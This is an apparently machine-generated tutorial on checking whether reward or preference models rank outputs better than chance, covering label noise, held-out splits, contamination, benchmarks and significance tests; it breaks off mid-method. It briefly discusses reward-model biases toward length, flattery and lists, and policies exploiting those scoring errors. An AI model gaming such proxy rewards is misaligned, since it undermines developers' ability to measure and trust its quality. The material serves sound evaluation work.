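# Testing whether a learned reward or preference model ranks better than chance, and whether the result survives repeated selection

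## What a learned ranking model does and what can be wrong with its scores

A learned ranking model is a machine-learning model that scores each output of another system so that a person or a program can order the outputs from worse to better. In work on large language models, it is called a reward model or preference model. Developers train such models on human judgments, on the judgments of other models, or on outcomes that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. The score is a proxy for the output's true quality, which is the average judgment of the intended raters or the verified outcome, and is slower or more expensive to obtain. A ranking model can score far more outputs than any panel of raters could read, but its scores may not match true quality, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone where the mismatches are.

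### From preference pairs to scores

The usual training data are pairs. A rater sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score s, that share becomes

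P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, the score. They run the chosen and the rejected response through it and compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss. The strength with which each pair pushes its two scores apart equals the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order, so pairs in the wrong order change the weights most and pairs already far apart in the right order hardly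 change them.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Because both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, the constant could even differ between prompts without changing the loss. The model is therefore trained to order responses within a prompt. Whether a score of 3 on one prompt indicates a better response than a 2 on another depends on how the network happens to generalize between prompts.

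The formula also makes assumptions about raters, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a fixed utility, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Under these assumptions, raters split more evenly between responses that are closer in utility, so their disagreement carries information about the size of the gap.

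Sun and colleagues point to a harder problem, which is sparse data. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one. That is too little to estimate a separate strength for each response, so the network has to predict strength from features of the text. It learns whatever features go with winning, including some that do not make a response better. The task is easier if the model only has to pick winners, because any rescaling of the true reward that keeps the order is then good enough.

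Developers can also get scores without training a model on pairs. They train outcome reward models on single answers marked right or wrong, and process reward models on separate steps of a solution. They can also prompt a general language model to grade outputs, and a model used this way is called a judge.

### How the scores are used

Best-of-N selection is the simplest use of a ranking model. The generating model draws N outputs for one prompt, the ranking model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 113 reward models and 16 completions per prompt, on tasks ranging from school mathematics to code. Average accuracy on their reward-model benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on the tasks.

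Developers also use the scores to filter training data. In rejection sampling, they generate many completions, rank them by score, and train on the best. A filter that applies one cut-off to all prompts relies on comparing scores across prompts, which same-prompt pairs do not determine.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm uses the score as a reward, making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The responses change during training, so the reward model may soon be scoring text unlike the responses in its own training pairs. Benchmark accuracy was a much weaker guide to results in this setting. In Malik and colleagues' runs with 17 reward models, results levelled off once a reward model was decent, and reward models that scored well on the benchmark often brought no improvement if they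 were built on a different base model from the one being trained.

A newer use is in loops that keep whichever version scores higher. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes systems that rewrite their own instructions, agents that revise their memories and tools, and searches that rewrite programs. Each proposes a change, scores it on a finite set of tasks and keeps it if it scores higher than the current version. Their experiments score versions by the share of correct answers, without a reward model, but the step of keeping the highest score is the same.

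### Three sources of error

A ranking model's scores may agree poorly with the labels, or surprisingly well, because the labels are wrong, the test is too small, or the model really is that bad or that good. Each cause calls for a different response.

Label noise is disagreement between a recorded label and true quality. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists annotator disagreement, subjective judgment and cognitive biases among the causes of label noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates mistakes from ambiguity, where several outputs are valid for different users. For example, one person may want a detailed answer that another finds too long. If true quality means the average judgment of the intended raters, an ambiguous pair still has a true order, though the raters may split as closely as 55 to 45. A single label is one draw from that split, and using more raters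 per pair brings the label closer to the average.

Estimates of label noise vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the rates for four public preference datasets: 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. Labels that were wrong 48% of the time would hardly differ from coin flips, so the SHP figure probably counts many pairs that have no clear winner, and all four estimates are best read as rough. Noise is also concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts, where a ranking model would be most useful. Noisy labels make the model learn wrong preferences in training and pull its measured accuracy towards 50% in testing.

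Sampling error arises because a different draw of prompts would have given a different result, and it is larger when there are fewer prompts. Hu and Tang show how to calculate it when two versions of a system are compared on the same n items. Only items on which the two versions get different results contribute to the measured difference. If q is the share of such items and Δ is the true difference in accuracy, the measured difference has variance v/n, where v = q − Δ². In their runs, v was between about 0.03 and 0.2. At v = 0.1, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is 7.9 percentage points with 16 items, 4.0 with 64 and 2.0 with 256, so quadrupling the number of items halves it. A real gain of three points would be about 0.4 standard errors with 16 items and 1.5 with 256.

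When several candidates face the same items and the same current version, Hu and Tang split this error into a part shared by all the candidates and a part specific to each. The shared part moves every measured gain up or down together, so it can change whether a loop accepts any candidate, but only the separate part can change which candidate ranks first.

Testing on more items reduces only sampling error. With a million noisily labeled pairs, measured accuracy is a very precise estimate of how often the model agrees with the noisy labels, and it still reflects every systematic mistake the model makes.

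Those regular mistakes are the remaining source of error, and researchers have documented many of them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the field. When they put a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answers, the models' accuracy on correct answers fell by 22.6% on average, and all five preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). An older reward model ordered the concise and wrong answers no better than chance but often ranked the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, made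 the opposite error and penalised padding even when the padded answer was right. The study also found errors tied to flattery, the position of an answer and the writing style of particular language models.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the scores with the majority of three human judgments. Across reward models and judge models, the model's preference went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. This was partly due to the training data. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time, and a model can learn from this to prefer lists.

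A scorer can beat chance using little more than response length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a language model applying a principle that favors longer responses reproduced 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena data and 57.7% in another dataset, PRISM. But length is sometimes a valid signal, since some longer answers are better because they contain more. Two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

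Random mistakes by individual raters tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs. But a habit that most raters share, such as a preference for lists, biases the labels in the same direction every time, so the model learns it.

### Why scoring again does not help

A ranking model's score can be written as the output's true quality, plus a mistake specific to that output, plus a random part that changes from one scoring to the next. Averaging k scorings divides the variance of the random part by k but does not reduce the mistake. A deterministic model always gives the same text the same score, so it has no random part, and a hundred scorings contain no more information than one. A judge that samples its verdicts does have a random part, which averaging reduces, but the average converges on the true quality plus the mistake.

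*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates both random and systematic error in a synthetic experiment. Each item is a list of 20 random numbers, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. The simulated annotator compares two true rewards after adding fresh random error, so it may order a close pair differently the second time. The simulated teacher model adds no random error but uses the wrong weights. If those weights point 45 degrees away from the true ones, geometry implies that the teacher gets the same quarter of all pairs in the wrong order every time.

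Training a ranking model several times and averaging the scores can reduce some of its errors, but not the ones that every run shares. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten scoring heads trained on the same data gave the same responses noticeably different scores, with variances between 3 and 14. Some of that spread may be harmless, because two heads can differ by a constant and still agree on every ranking. Where they disagree about order, at least some of the error is specific to one training run, and averaging can reduce it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of scoring errors but don't eliminate it, because the members often share the same systematic errors.

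### Three questions and one example

Anyone who plans to select outputs by these scores needs to answer three questions in order. First, does the model rank better than chance on held-out data, meaning labelled prompts and outputs that weren't used to train, tune or choose it? Second, does the ranking hold among the few highest-scoring outputs, which are the ones selection draws from and where outputs that the model overrates tend to collect? Third, is the evidence still valid after the same scores or test items have been used over many rounds to decide what to keep?

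The numbers here come from an invented case in which a team has 400 held-out prompts and 8 drafts for each, or 3,200 drafts in all. Eight drafts make 28 pairs, so there are 11,200 pairs, but they amount to far fewer than 11,200 independent observations because pairs from the same prompt share drafts as well as the prompt. Lambert describes the same problem in training, in which the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, and a reward model overfitted when the resulting pairs were treated as unrelated training data.

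Within each prompt, the correlation between score and true quality is 0.3. A draft that scores one standard deviation above its prompt's average is therefore, on average, 0.3 standard deviations better than that prompt's average draft. True quality still varies around this expected value with a standard deviation of 0.95, compared with 1 when the score is ignored. The score gives some information about quality, but only a little, and any one high-scoring draft may well be worse than other drafts for the same prompt.

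Correlations of about 0.3 occur in practice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a GPT-5 judge's scores with reference labels on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but 0.27 within prompts. The overall correlation is higher because some prompts draw good responses from every system and others draw poor ones. Scores that reflect this difference can correlate fairly well with the labels overall, even if they don't identify the best of the four responses to a prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The scorer was a prompted judge, not a trained reward model, and the four responses came from several model set-ups, so the study shows only that 0.3 is a plausible value.

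The calculations with this example treat score and quality as normally distributed only to simplify the arithmetic. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 distinct score values, and the quality of an answer that is simply right or wrong has two possible values.

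## Building the held-out set and its labels

Before computing any accuracy, the team chooses how to divide the data, which outputs to include, who labels them, and how far to trust the labels. These choices partly determine whether a ranking model beats chance on held-out data.

### Splitting by prompt or larger group

Splitting the data by prompt keeps all the drafts and pairs for a prompt on the same side, so the model isn't tested on drafts it saw in training. Suppose the team labels all 28 pairs for each prompt and instead puts a random fifth of the pairs in the test set. Each draft in a test pair also appears in six other pairs. The chance that all six are in the test set too is about 0.2⁶, or 6 in 100,000, so the model has almost certainly trained on both drafts. It may have learned which of them usually wins, and can then order the test pair correctly without having learned what makes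 a draft good.

Prompts form clusters too, since one customer may send the same request forty times with a different name each time. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), capped each user at 200 prompts, removed prompts that shared a long opening, and then split the data by user so that nobody in the training set also appeared in the validation or test set.

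The right unit to hold out depends on what the ranking model will face in use. If it will score prompts from new customers, the team should hold out whole customers. If it will stay in service for months, the test set should come from the latest period. If the team expects to replace the generating model, it should hold out every output of at least one such model. These splits usually give lower accuracy than a random split by prompt, but they predict accuracy in use better. A change of prompt source alone can matter. When Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on one collection of prompts with a reward model trained only on another, results dropped sharply.

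Splitting the data by prompt still fails if the training data contains a near copy of a test prompt. Lambert describes the usual search as looking for shared runs of words, called n-grams, or shared strings of about 50 characters. The developers of the Tülu 3 language models searched for shared runs of eight words and found prompts from popular evaluations in popular open training datasets. Exact matching misses a mathematics problem with the same words and different numbers, while n-gram searches also flag stock phrases. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, searched for runs of 13 words and found on inspection that about 23% of the flagged items were false alarms. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a narrower rule that removes a training prompt if it matches a test prompt exactly, or if the two share both n-grams and a specific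 detail, such as a quoted title, a named entity or a source document. The rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. Paraphrases may share no long n-gram, so a search for them has to compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

Leakage can add a lot to a score. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a language model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The same model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks averaged 53.3%. That experiment tested question answering, and the effect on ranking models is less predictable. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and that its models scored higher after those prompts were removed. Perhaps the training pairs for those prompts favored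 different qualities than the benchmark does. Since the team cannot know in advance whether an overlap will raise or lower the score, it should remove all overlaps. Release dates help with public test data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks that came out no more than a month before the base model, which left little time for them to enter its training data.

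Information also leaks when the same annotators contribute to both the training and held-out sets. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, re-split three language-understanding datasets so that the two sets shared no annotators. On OpenBookQA, a science question dataset, accuracy on held-out groups of five annotators was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. A companion test held out one prolific annotator at a time. Moving a small share of that person's questions into training raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, so the gap was not simply due to harder questions. On MNLI, a much larger dataset, the same step changed accuracy little.

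Those annotators wrote the text, whereas preference raters only choose between texts, so the effect may be smaller for ranking models. Raters still have habits a model can learn. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who supplied its training labels, because success shows only that the model fits their judgments. The InstructGPT developers therefore hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data.

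### Outputs from the system that the model will rank

Measured accuracy applies to the outputs in the test set, and old preference data often contains easier comparisons than the model will have to make in use. In best-of-eight selection, the model has to rank eight drafts from one system, which may differ only in a detail. Public datasets vary a good deal in how similar their paired responses are. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared the embeddings of paired responses and found many more close pairs in HH-RLHF, whose responses come from one family of models, than in UltraFeedback.

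A reward model can look excellent on one held-out set and mediocre on another. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 chose the better response 94.3% of the time on RewardBench but agreed with only 63.6% of the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a later benchmark. Noise in individual votes explains some of this gap, but probably not all. As the leading open models rose from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench, they did not improve consistently on seven newer benchmarks.

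Some test sets create wrong answers by altering a good response or changing the prompt. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object that these errors do not resemble the ones a language model makes on its own. It is safer to sample drafts from the policy, the language model whose outputs the scores will rank, with the prompt format and sampling settings it will use in practice. For the 400-prompt example, that means eight fresh drafts per prompt from the current version. If training later changes the policy, the team needs new drafts and new labels.

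Filtering prompts also changes what the accuracy measures. For the part of PPE with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues dropped prompts on which every response was right or every response was wrong, since no ranking could help there. With a few exceptions, they also dropped prompts with under 10% or over 90% correct responses. This makes the benchmark efficient, but the accuracy then applies only to prompts of medium difficulty. A team that wants to predict how much selection will help in deployment should filter lightly and record how many prompts it discarded.

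Realistic drafts are harder to label. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* notes that pairs of similar outputs from a single policy often have no clear winner. Agreement with the hired labelers was 38% on a sentiment task and 46% on summarization, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Independent labels

When a program can check the outcome, such as by running unit tests on code, the label does not depend on anyone's taste in style. But the check can fail. Malik and colleagues verified every mathematics item in RewardBench 2 by hand because software that extracts final answers is brittle.

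For everything else, the labels should come from the intended raters, who should see the drafts in random order and without scores. A rater who knows which draft the model preferred may look for reasons to agree. Liu and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with a team of fewer than 20 annotators producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At those rates, one label for each of the example's 11,200 pairs would cost between $1,120 and $7,840 and take four to six weeks. The team could instead match each draft with only one other, for four pairs per prompt and 1,600 in all, and use the savings to have three raters label each pair.

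Language-model judges are cheaper still, and they agree with one another more often. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, human annotators agreed in nearly 80% of cases and language models in more than 90%. The models may have made fewer careless mistakes, or they may have learned the same preferences from similar training data. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A judge from that group could make the same mistakes as the ranking model and so label them as correct.

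In *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-4 model scored the responses that make up the test pairs, and GPT-4o, a model from the same family, ranked first overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o on the helpfulness half, so GPT-4o's lead may be genuine, but we can't tell from these labels alone whether they favored it. Frick and colleagues avoided this problem in *PPE* by not using language-model judges for labels.

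A team that needs a language-model judge can check it against human labels on a random subset. When Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs, language models alone matched the verified label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. When the models also had human guidance and similar human-labelled pairs as examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. Some of that gain may come from imitating those particular annotators, because the examples came from the same body of human labels.

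### Correcting for label noise

Let a be the model's true pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the order of true quality, and let q be the probability that a recorded label is right. The model agrees with a label when both are right, which has probability a·q, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1−a)(1−q). Adding the two gives

observed accuracy = a·q + (1−a)(1−q).

If scores and quality are normally distributed, the example's correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a true accuracy of 59.7%. If labels are right 80% of the time, observed accuracy is 0.597 × 0.8 + 0.403 × 0.2 = 0.558, or 55.8%.

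The same formula can be written as

observed accuracy − ½ = (2q − 1)(a − ½).

At q = 80%, noise shrinks the margin over chance by 40%, from 9.7 to 5.8 points. Dividing the observed margin by 2q − 1 recovers the true one if q is known. If q could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, an observed accuracy of 55.8% could mean a true accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6%. The division also magnifies the sampling error. But under this formula, noise cannot create a false pass, because a model at 50% stays at 50% for any q.

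Careful labelling may matter more in the test set than in the training set. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels for 16 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model kept more than 90% of its peak accuracy in 13 of them. Flipping 30% of the labels in a perfectly labelled test set would cut the measured margin over chance by 60%.

Repeated ratings give an estimate of q. Two raters who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A = q² + (1−q)², and

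q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The InstructGPT developers reported 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced training data and 77.3% among the second group. If each comparison had only two possible answers, these rates imply that single labels were right about 84% and 87% of the time. *TaP* reports nearly 80% agreement, against a usual range it gives as 60% to 75%, which implies that single labels were right just under 89% of the time. Adding raters per pair quickly improves label accuracy. If single labels are right 80% of the time (q = 80%), a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which would raise the example's observed accuracy from 55.8% to 57.7%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several ratings per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM.

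The estimate cannot distinguish a q of 40% from a q of 60%, because both produce the same agreement. Labels are sometimes worse than chance. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human preferences on two simulated robot-hand tasks contradicted the task's reward in 60% and 55% of cases. A good ranking model would appear worse than chance when measured against such labels. Only a check against outcomes or trusted experts can reveal that the labels are worse than chance.

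Raw agreement can also be misleading when one answer dominates. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language-model judges agreed in 84.3% of cases on whether retrieved documents supported a response, but they had labelled 86% of responses "fully supported". Judges labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore below 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the responses in each pair are in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so this problem doesn't arise.

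A model can be "above human agreement", as developers sometimes report, and still be well short of the best possible accuracy. If raters agree with each other 72.6% of the time, a perfect ranking model would match a single rater's label about 84% of the time, so a model that scores 75% is above human agreement but well below that ceiling. Such a model predicts one rater's choice better than another rater does, which is easier for a model trained on thousands of raters because their individual errors have partly averaged out.

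The comparison is even harder when the labels come from a model. In *RMB*, human annotators agreed with the GPT-4 labels on 75.4% of a sample of helpfulness pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 83.8% of the full set. Claude's higher agreement with GPT-4 is weak evidence of whether Claude or the annotators judged helpfulness better. When annotators disagree because of taste rather than error, one option is to predict each annotator's labels separately. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, covers methods for doing this.

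### When errors coincide

The correction assumes that the label is equally likely to be wrong on pairs the model gets right and pairs it gets wrong. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) distinguishes uniform noise from noise that varies with the pair. Labels are usually noisier on pairs that are close in quality. The simulated annotator in *ABC-Align*, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5, mislabels 31% of pairs with a quality gap of 0.25 and 2% of pairs with a gap of 1.

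Ranking models, like the labels, are most reliable on pairs that are far apart and near chance on close ones. Suppose half the pairs are close, with model accuracy a = 52% and label accuracy q = 62%, and half are far apart, with a = 67.4% and q = 98%. The averages are still 59.7% and 80%, but the observed accuracy is 58.6%, not 55.8%. Correcting it with q = 80% gives 64.3%, nearly five points too high. Estimating q from rater agreement across easy and hard pairs makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Two raters would agree on 74.5% of these pairs, which implies a q of 85%. Using that estimate lowers the corrected accuracy to 62.3%, which is still too high. A better approach is to collect at least three ratings per pair and report accuracy separately for unanimous and divided pairs. Dropping the divided pairs raises the measured accuracy but limits the result to easy decisions.

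Shared bias does more damage, because the labels and the model make the same mistakes on the same pairs. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and the labels are right 80% of the time. If the model gets every mislabelled pair wrong, it agrees with all the wrong labels, and its observed accuracy is 70%. A judge and a ranking model that both overrate long answers could produce this kind of error.

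### How three benchmarks build their sets

RewardBench 2, PPE and RMGAP, a benchmark from May 2026 by Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, make these choices differently.

| Set | Prompts | Outputs | Source of the label | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865, about 70% of them unseen human prompts | mostly four per prompt, one of them right | a different check for each domain | 25% |
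| PPE, human preference | 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena | two, from a pool of 20 models | one user's vote | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 from five public benchmarks | 32 from one model | the benchmark's own answer check | 50% on pairs |
| RMGAP | 1,097 instances, with 12 prompts each | four per instance | the style that the prompt asks for | 50% on pairs, 25% for best of four |

RewardBench 2's greatest strength is its protection against leakage. Malik and colleagues took most of its prompts from unreleased conversations with chatbots and checked every prompt for overlap with twenty common evaluations. The best-of-four format resembles selection more closely than pairs do, and it lowers the score expected from guessing. The labels are more reliable in some domains than in others. Programs verify whether a response obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", while a response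 is labeled factually accurate only if two language models both rate it that way. In the Focus domain, the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt, so they are the manufactured kind that Frick and colleagues distrust. The benchmark's leading model scores 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on precise instructions.

PPE is closer to real use. Its human votes come from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages, so no small group's habits dominate. But with one vote per comparison, the data give no direct estimate of q, and Frick and colleagues leave out comparisons that users called a tie. The correctness half has 32 responses by the same model for each prompt, which makes it the nearest public equivalent of the 8-draft example. Its prompts are public, so a ranking model or its base model may have been trained on them. The two kinds of label can disagree about what is good. In results published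 online for *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues report that a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel matched 59.8% of human votes on hard prompts but picked the correct response in only 46% of pairs with one right and one wrong response. If the human half leaks, fresh votes from Chatbot Arena can replace it.

RMGAP tests whether a ranking model adapts to what a user asks for. For each seed prompt, language models write four responses in distinct styles, then a new prompt to suit each response, then two paraphrases of each new prompt. The correct answer is the response the prompt was written for, so the labels need no raters. The labels are valid only if the prompt makes that response the best of the four. Two language models reviewed this for every instance, and people checked a random 20%. Zhou and Li removed duplicates among the seed prompts by exact match and by embedding,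 but the seeds came from public benchmarks. The best of 24 model configurations ordered 69.97% of pairs correctly. The set has 13,164 prompts but only 1,097 independent instances, because the 12 prompts in each instance share four responses.

These sets can help the team choose which ranking models to try, but they cannot replace the 400 labelled prompts because they contain no drafts from the team's own policy.

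### Sealing an audit set

A held-out set stops being held out once its results influence a decision. In each of eight iterations, Liu and colleagues used their human-verified pairs to pick the best version of the reward model, and used the pairs the model got wrong to decide which training data to collect next. They also kept a separate human-labelled set as a check and did not use its scores to make any decisions.

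The team in the example should do the same before it sees any result. It should collect more prompts than the 400 it plans to work with and set some aside at random as an audit set, keeping all prompts from the same customer or other group together so that no near copy of an audit prompt stays in the working set. The same raters should label both sets over the same weeks under the same instructions, because labels collected later could differ for reasons unrelated to the ranking model. Someone who takes no part in choosing models should then hold the audit labels, along with a dated note of the accuracy measure, the treatment of ties and the rules for excluding items. The audit set becomes a weaker test each time the team uses it to make a decision, so the team should also record in the note when it will open the set.

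## Testing pairwise accuracy against chance

Once the team has its labels and has set aside the audit set, it can count how often the model orders the drafts for the 400 working prompts correctly. An accuracy above 50% proves little by itself, because a model with no information will score above 50% about half the time. The fewer independent comparisons there are, the further above 50% such a model can plausibly score by luck.

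### One pair per prompt

The simplest valid test uses one pair per prompt. The team picks two of the eight drafts at random, before looking at any scores, and counts the prompts where the model scores the better draft higher. Different prompts share no drafts, so the 400 comparisons are independent unless a common customer or template links them. A model with no information gets each one right with probability ½. The exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of all counts at least as far from 200 as the observed count.

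The running example's expected accuracy follows from its correlation of 0.3. For two drafts of the same prompt, the model is wrong when the difference in score and the difference in quality have opposite signs. If both differences are normally distributed with correlation ρ, that happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

At ρ = 0.3 this gives 59.7%, the pairwise accuracy in the running example. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) models the score as true quality plus independent noise, expresses the same relation as an integral, and solves it numerically.

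With labels that are right 80% of the time, the expected accuracy drops to 55.8%, or about 223 correct pairs out of 400. Under chance the standard error is 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points, so the result lies 2.3 standard errors above 50%. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.024. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 50.9% to 60.5%. After correction for label noise, the interval for true accuracy is 51.4% to 67.6%, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.04 and 0.52. The test shows that the model has some information but gives only a very imprecise estimate of how much.

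The team should also work out beforehand how likely the test is to succeed. With 400 pairs, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 221 correct. A model with an expected accuracy of 55.8% reaches that number only 61% of the time, so this useful model would fail about four times in ten. For a 90% chance of passing at an expected accuracy p, the number of prompts has to be about

n = [(1.96 × ½ + 1.28 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − ½)]².

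That gives roughly 775 prompts. The exact test needs about 790 because it is slightly conservative. Perfect labels would reduce the number to about 275, and taking the majority vote of three raters would reduce it to about 440. But labeling 440 prompts three times takes 1,320 labels, so a team with plenty of prompts does better by labeling more prompts once each. If a team has only 400 prompts, using three raters per prompt raises its chance of passing the test from 61% to about 85%.

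### Using all 28 pairs

Testing one pair per prompt wastes most of the data, because a full ranking of the eight drafts gives the order of all 28 pairs. Treating the 11,200 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.5/√11,200, or 0.47 percentage points. This is too small because results for pairs that share a draft tend to be positively correlated.

If the true order of three drafts, best first, is A, B, C and a model scores them at random, it ranks both A-B and A-C correctly whenever A gets the highest score, which happens one time in three. It would rank two pairs with no draft in common correctly one time in four, so the covariance between the A-B and A-C results is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The two pairs that share C have the same covariance. The model ranks both pairs that share B correctly only if it gets the whole order right, which happens one time in six, so their covariance is 1/6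 − 1/4 = −1/12. The three covariances sum to 1/12.

Eight drafts contain 56 trios, and each covariance counts twice in the variance of a sum. The number of correct pairs for one prompt therefore has variance

28 × ¼ + 56 × 2 × 1/12 = 7 + 9.33 = 16.33,

where independent pairs would have a variance of 7. The standard deviation is 4.04 pairs out of 28, or 14.4 points of accuracy, and averaging over 400 prompts divides it by 20. The correct standard error is 0.72 points.

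Kendall's rank correlation τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, gives the same result. For n drafts in random order, its variance is 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)), or 1/12 for eight drafts. Accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so at chance, accuracy on one prompt has the same variance as accuracy on 1/Var(τ) independent pairs. The 28 pairs from eight drafts are therefore equivalent to 12 independent pairs per prompt, or 4,800 for the whole set. The 6 pairs from four drafts are equivalent to 4.2 independent pairs, and the 496 pairs from 32 drafts to only 65.

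The outcomes of pairs that share a response are correlated in real test sets too. On RMGAP, a ranking model has to place the right response above three others. The leading model in Zhou and Li's results had a pairwise accuracy of 70%. If the three comparisons were independent, it would win all of them about 34% of the time, but it won all three 49% of the time.

If a team ignores the dependence and uses the naive standard error, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly pass about 20% of models that rank no better than chance.

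The designs below all use the 400 prompts. The expected z assumes that 80% of the labels are right and that their errors are unrelated to the model's.

| Design | Labels | Standard error under chance | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random pair per prompt | 400 | 2.50 points | 2.3 |
| Four pairs per prompt with no draft in common | 1,600 | 1.25 points | 4.7 |
| The same four pairs, majority of three raters | 4,800 | 1.25 points | 6.1 |
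| All 28 pairs, from one ranking per prompt | 400 rankings | 0.72 points | 8.1 |
| All 28 pairs, each labelled separately | 11,200 | 0.57 points | 10.1 |

Pairs with no draft in common are independent under chance, so four such pairs count as four independent observations. They give more information for the money when each pair costs the same to label. Labelling all 28 pairs separately gives a smaller standard error than one ranking because independent label errors reduce the correlation between pairs that share a draft, but it takes 28 judgments per prompt. Ranking eight long answers is also hard, and a tired rater's ranking may be right less than 80% of the time.

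### Shuffling and resampling

The formula for τ assumes a complete ranking without ties. Two general methods work without that assumption, and a short program can run both.

A permutation test shuffles the scores within each prompt:

1. Compute the model's accuracy over all labelled pairs.
2. For each prompt, reassign its eight scores to its eight drafts at random, and leave the labels alone.
3. Compute the accuracy again.
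4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 shuffled accuracies.
5. Count the shuffled accuracies at least as far from 50% as the real one, add one, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

The shuffling must stay within prompts, or differences between easy and hard prompts could pass for skill at ranking.

A prompt-level bootstrap gives a confidence interval instead of a p-value:

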